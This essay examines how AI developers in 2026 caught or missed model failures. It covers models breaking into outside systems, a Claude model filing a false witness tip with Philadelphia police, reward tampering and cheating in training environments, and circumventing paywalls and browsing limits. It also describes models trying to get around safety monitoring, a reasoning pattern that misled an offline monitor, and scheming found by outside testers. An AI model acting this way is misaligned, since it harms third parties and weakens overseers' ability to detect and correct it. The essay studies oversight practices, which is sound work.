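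Automated reviewers can make the same mistake as the July report. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the incident transcripts. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. A developer could reduce the risk by having one monitor read only the model's actions, without its reasoning.

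Anthropic's approach in July was defensible. It published its report a week after starting its review and presented it as its current understanding. Waiting until September would have kept other developers from learning about the problem sooner. A provisional judgement does little damage if someone is required to revisit it. Press attention and a forthcoming outside review made a second look at these incidents very likely. Without that scrutiny, an ordinary finding labelled "operational" would probably have kept that label.

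### The transcripts missing from the first search

The July review also missed some of the evidence, a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Anthropic had used AI agents to scan about 141,000 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

Staff found the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it failed to abort its task. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the problem was at least three months older than Anthropic had thought.

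In this case, preparing a handoff recovered a finding. A team searching for its own failures can stop when it has found some, and may never learn that its list of places to look was incomplete. Someone who has promised an outsider all the relevant material has to work out what that includes. A developer could get some of the same benefit internally by asking a second team to compile the list from scratch and comparing the two.

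Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but limited check, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The investigators also knew about these four when they designed the search, so it may be better at finding them than at finding something different. The scan's result covers only cases of "similar or worse severity", so it doesn't rule out milder ones.

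Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. OpenAI had limited METR mostly to the days around its own incident, which would have made it harder to find an earlier case like the one from January.

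### Correct warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's flawed training environments were easier to catch, because its monitors had already flagged many of them. But reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags, and confirmed problems piled up faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers no longer recognised the problems they had dismissed, while those in the backlog were still known but no longer treated as urgent. The effect on the model could be the same in both cases if training continued in the meantime.

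Delays in repairing flawed environments can matter because models learn quickly. Suppose reviewers confirm 50 flawed environments a week and the environments' owners repair 40. After ten weeks, 100 are waiting, and a newly confirmed one will wait two and a half weeks for repair. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic model learned an unwanted habit in three days of training or less.

A single flawed environment, such as a programming exercise with a loophole in its scoring, also looks minor, and a reviewer who considers it alone has little reason to stop a training run. To study the combined effect of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the resulting model tampered with its own rewards, gave bioweapon-building advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring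 so it could cheat.

That experiment shows the effect of concentrated exposure, which is probably much worse than that of a few bad environments among many good ones. Anthropic suspects that its failure to remove every flaw contributed to the break-ins, but its September assessment only partly supports this. Investigators found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. They found no single root cause. The dismissed flags were real losses, but nobody has shown that any of them led to a particular incident.

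Another fault from the same period could have damaged the evidence for later findings. Anthropic discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Human reviewers and automated monitors rely on that reasoning to tell a mistake from a deliberate violation, so a model that had learned to hide its motives would make later failures harder to triage.

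The company says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects environment owners to help make the monitors more precise. Better precision may matter as much as stricter criteria, because reviewers who see fewer false alarms have less reason to dismiss flags without checking them properly. But an owner whose environment has been flagged has an interest in calling the flag a false positive.

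### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

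Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was made, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Slow communication by people who already knew about the tip can explain only the last nine of the 81 days.

Anthropic has not fully explained the first 72 days. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, an article for a Ukrainian news site, that the discovery came from a review of the company's models' activity that began in July. Before that summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review covering one transcript in ten would have a 90% chance of missing something that happened once. That would explain the delay if the task was part of an evaluation, but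 Anthropic's disclosure covers both evaluations and internal use, and it is unclear which this was.

The very large search that Anthropic described on September 9 did not lead it to report the tip either. The search may not have included this transcript. If it did, the method was badly suited to finding the tip, because the first scan looked for signs of internet access, which would be expected in a task meant to use live webpages. The model also entered false information in a public form without breaking into anything, so a reviewer looking for break-ins could have read the transcript without flagging it.

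The nine days after the discovery are easier to compare. In July, Anthropic identified three break-ins on a Friday and told its contractor and the companies it could reach the following Monday. In October, it had to notify several government agencies and also briefed the White House, which may have slowed its response. But a false murder tip can waste detectives' time every day it goes uncorrected, and telling one police department that a submission is false doesn't require a finished investigation.

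In this case, the tip did no such harm because it was marked as spam in the police website's records and nobody forwarded it, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. That also meant no detective would ask where it came from. The companies that Anthropic reached after the July break-ins had not noticed the break-ins either. A developer therefore can't assume that the people affected by a failure will report it if its own monitoring misses it.

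Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) sorts its cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. It describes their impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins.

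One false form is plausibly a smaller matter than a long attack on a real company. But the low impact in Philadelphia depended on how the police site handled the tip, and the model would have done the same thing if a detective had received it. Rating the behaviour by its result has the same weakness as rating hospital errors by their outcome.

The category "submitting a sensitive form" also describes the action, as "file handling" does for the deleted log. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits a model that gets past a paywall, but it doesn't fit the tip very well, because the instructions allowed it to submit forms. The model also pretended to be a witness, which is more worrying. A rule against submitting forms would prevent another false tip through a website,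 but it would not stop a model from inventing testimony in an email.

### Two findings that led to action

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training because Claude Mythos Preview had written notes to a nonexistent reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty, by piling on disclaimers and caveats.

This finding was easier to act on than the testers' unease about GPT-4o. The notes appeared in plain text in the model's replies and code comments, and anyone could see that they made no sense on a task without a reviewer. People did not have to agree about the model's motives, and they could point to a saved version from before the behaviour began. The remedy also set training back by only three days.

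The rollback removed behaviours that staff had recognised, which was all it could be expected to do, but it did not make the model safe in other respects. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview had recklessly searched a computer for users' login details.

The other example came from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming. It examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) records that Apollo found so much scheming and deception in that version that it advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic did not release that version, and said it had a fault that the company had since fixed. Apollo thought the model's attempts at deception would probably have failed in practice.

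Apollo's finding was hard to downgrade by accident because it came with a recommendation not to release that version of the model. Anyone who ignored the recommendation would know they were overruling the people who tested the model, whereas a triager can turn "slightly off" into a low severity level without noticing that anything has changed. The system card was also Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, so the finding had an obvious place in the published record.

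These examples don't show how much the clarity of the evidence mattered compared with the disruption of acting on it. Developers usually keep training an early version anyway, so taking Apollo's advice may not have delayed the release. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have fixed the fault without that advice. Its month-long freeze on changes to training environments in April suggests that the company will accept more disruption at least sometimes. But by then it had evidence of trouble across its whole training system, whereas the evaluator who found the deleted log had three transcripts.

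### What developers choose to publish

In all four late cases, someone eventually recognised the failure. A finding that a developer dropped for good would not appear among them, because nobody would know there was anything to disclose. The published cases can therefore show how findings come to be taken less seriously, but not how often this happens.

Published cases of late recognition can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose two companies each have 100 serious findings. The first repairs 80 promptly, recognises the seriousness of 15 late and never recognises that of the other five. The second repairs 50 promptly, recognises five late and never recognises 45. If both publish every case they recognised late, the first company will report three times as many, although it left far fewer unrecognised.

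Most of these cases also came to light with help from outside. Millions of people could see how the updated GPT-4o behaved. Anthropic started its July search because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and found the January break-in because it was preparing material for METR. Failures that attract no outside attention may be much more common, and they may get lost at other steps. The dismissed training flags are the only case here that nobody outside could have noticed. They are also the case with the fewest details, since Anthropic did not say how many flags were wrongly dismissed or describe any of them.

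Developers choose which cases to publish and how to explain them. OpenAI attributes the GPT-4o release to a misreading of evidence, and Anthropic stresses good intentions under time pressure. Both explanations may be right, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer them to one in which managers understood the warning and put the schedule first. The two successes may also be unrepresentative, since developers have good reason to publicise a rollback that worked.

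Some of the gaps have good reasons. In October, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and many of the details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But the date Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip comes from a police statement. For the other agencies, outsiders can't tell whether the delay was shorter or longer. Anthropic says it will set clear criteria for what it reports and when, which would at least let readers judge whether a missing case should have been reported.

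The way these cases were selected makes it hardest to judge whether new kinds of failure are the most likely to be lost. At first sight, the cases suggest that they are not. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy long before April 2025, and Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier reports. In one business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had previously called unethical. Cheating in training was also an old problem. In these three cases, staff knew the type of failure but had no suitable test for it, misjudged its cause or underestimated how serious it could become.

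But a failure is also easier to recognise afterwards if it already has a name. Anthropic could look back at the July transcripts and see biased reasoning because it already had a concept of it. If a model had failed in a way that nobody had thought of, a second reviewer would have been as likely as the first to overlook it, and the case would not have reached the public.
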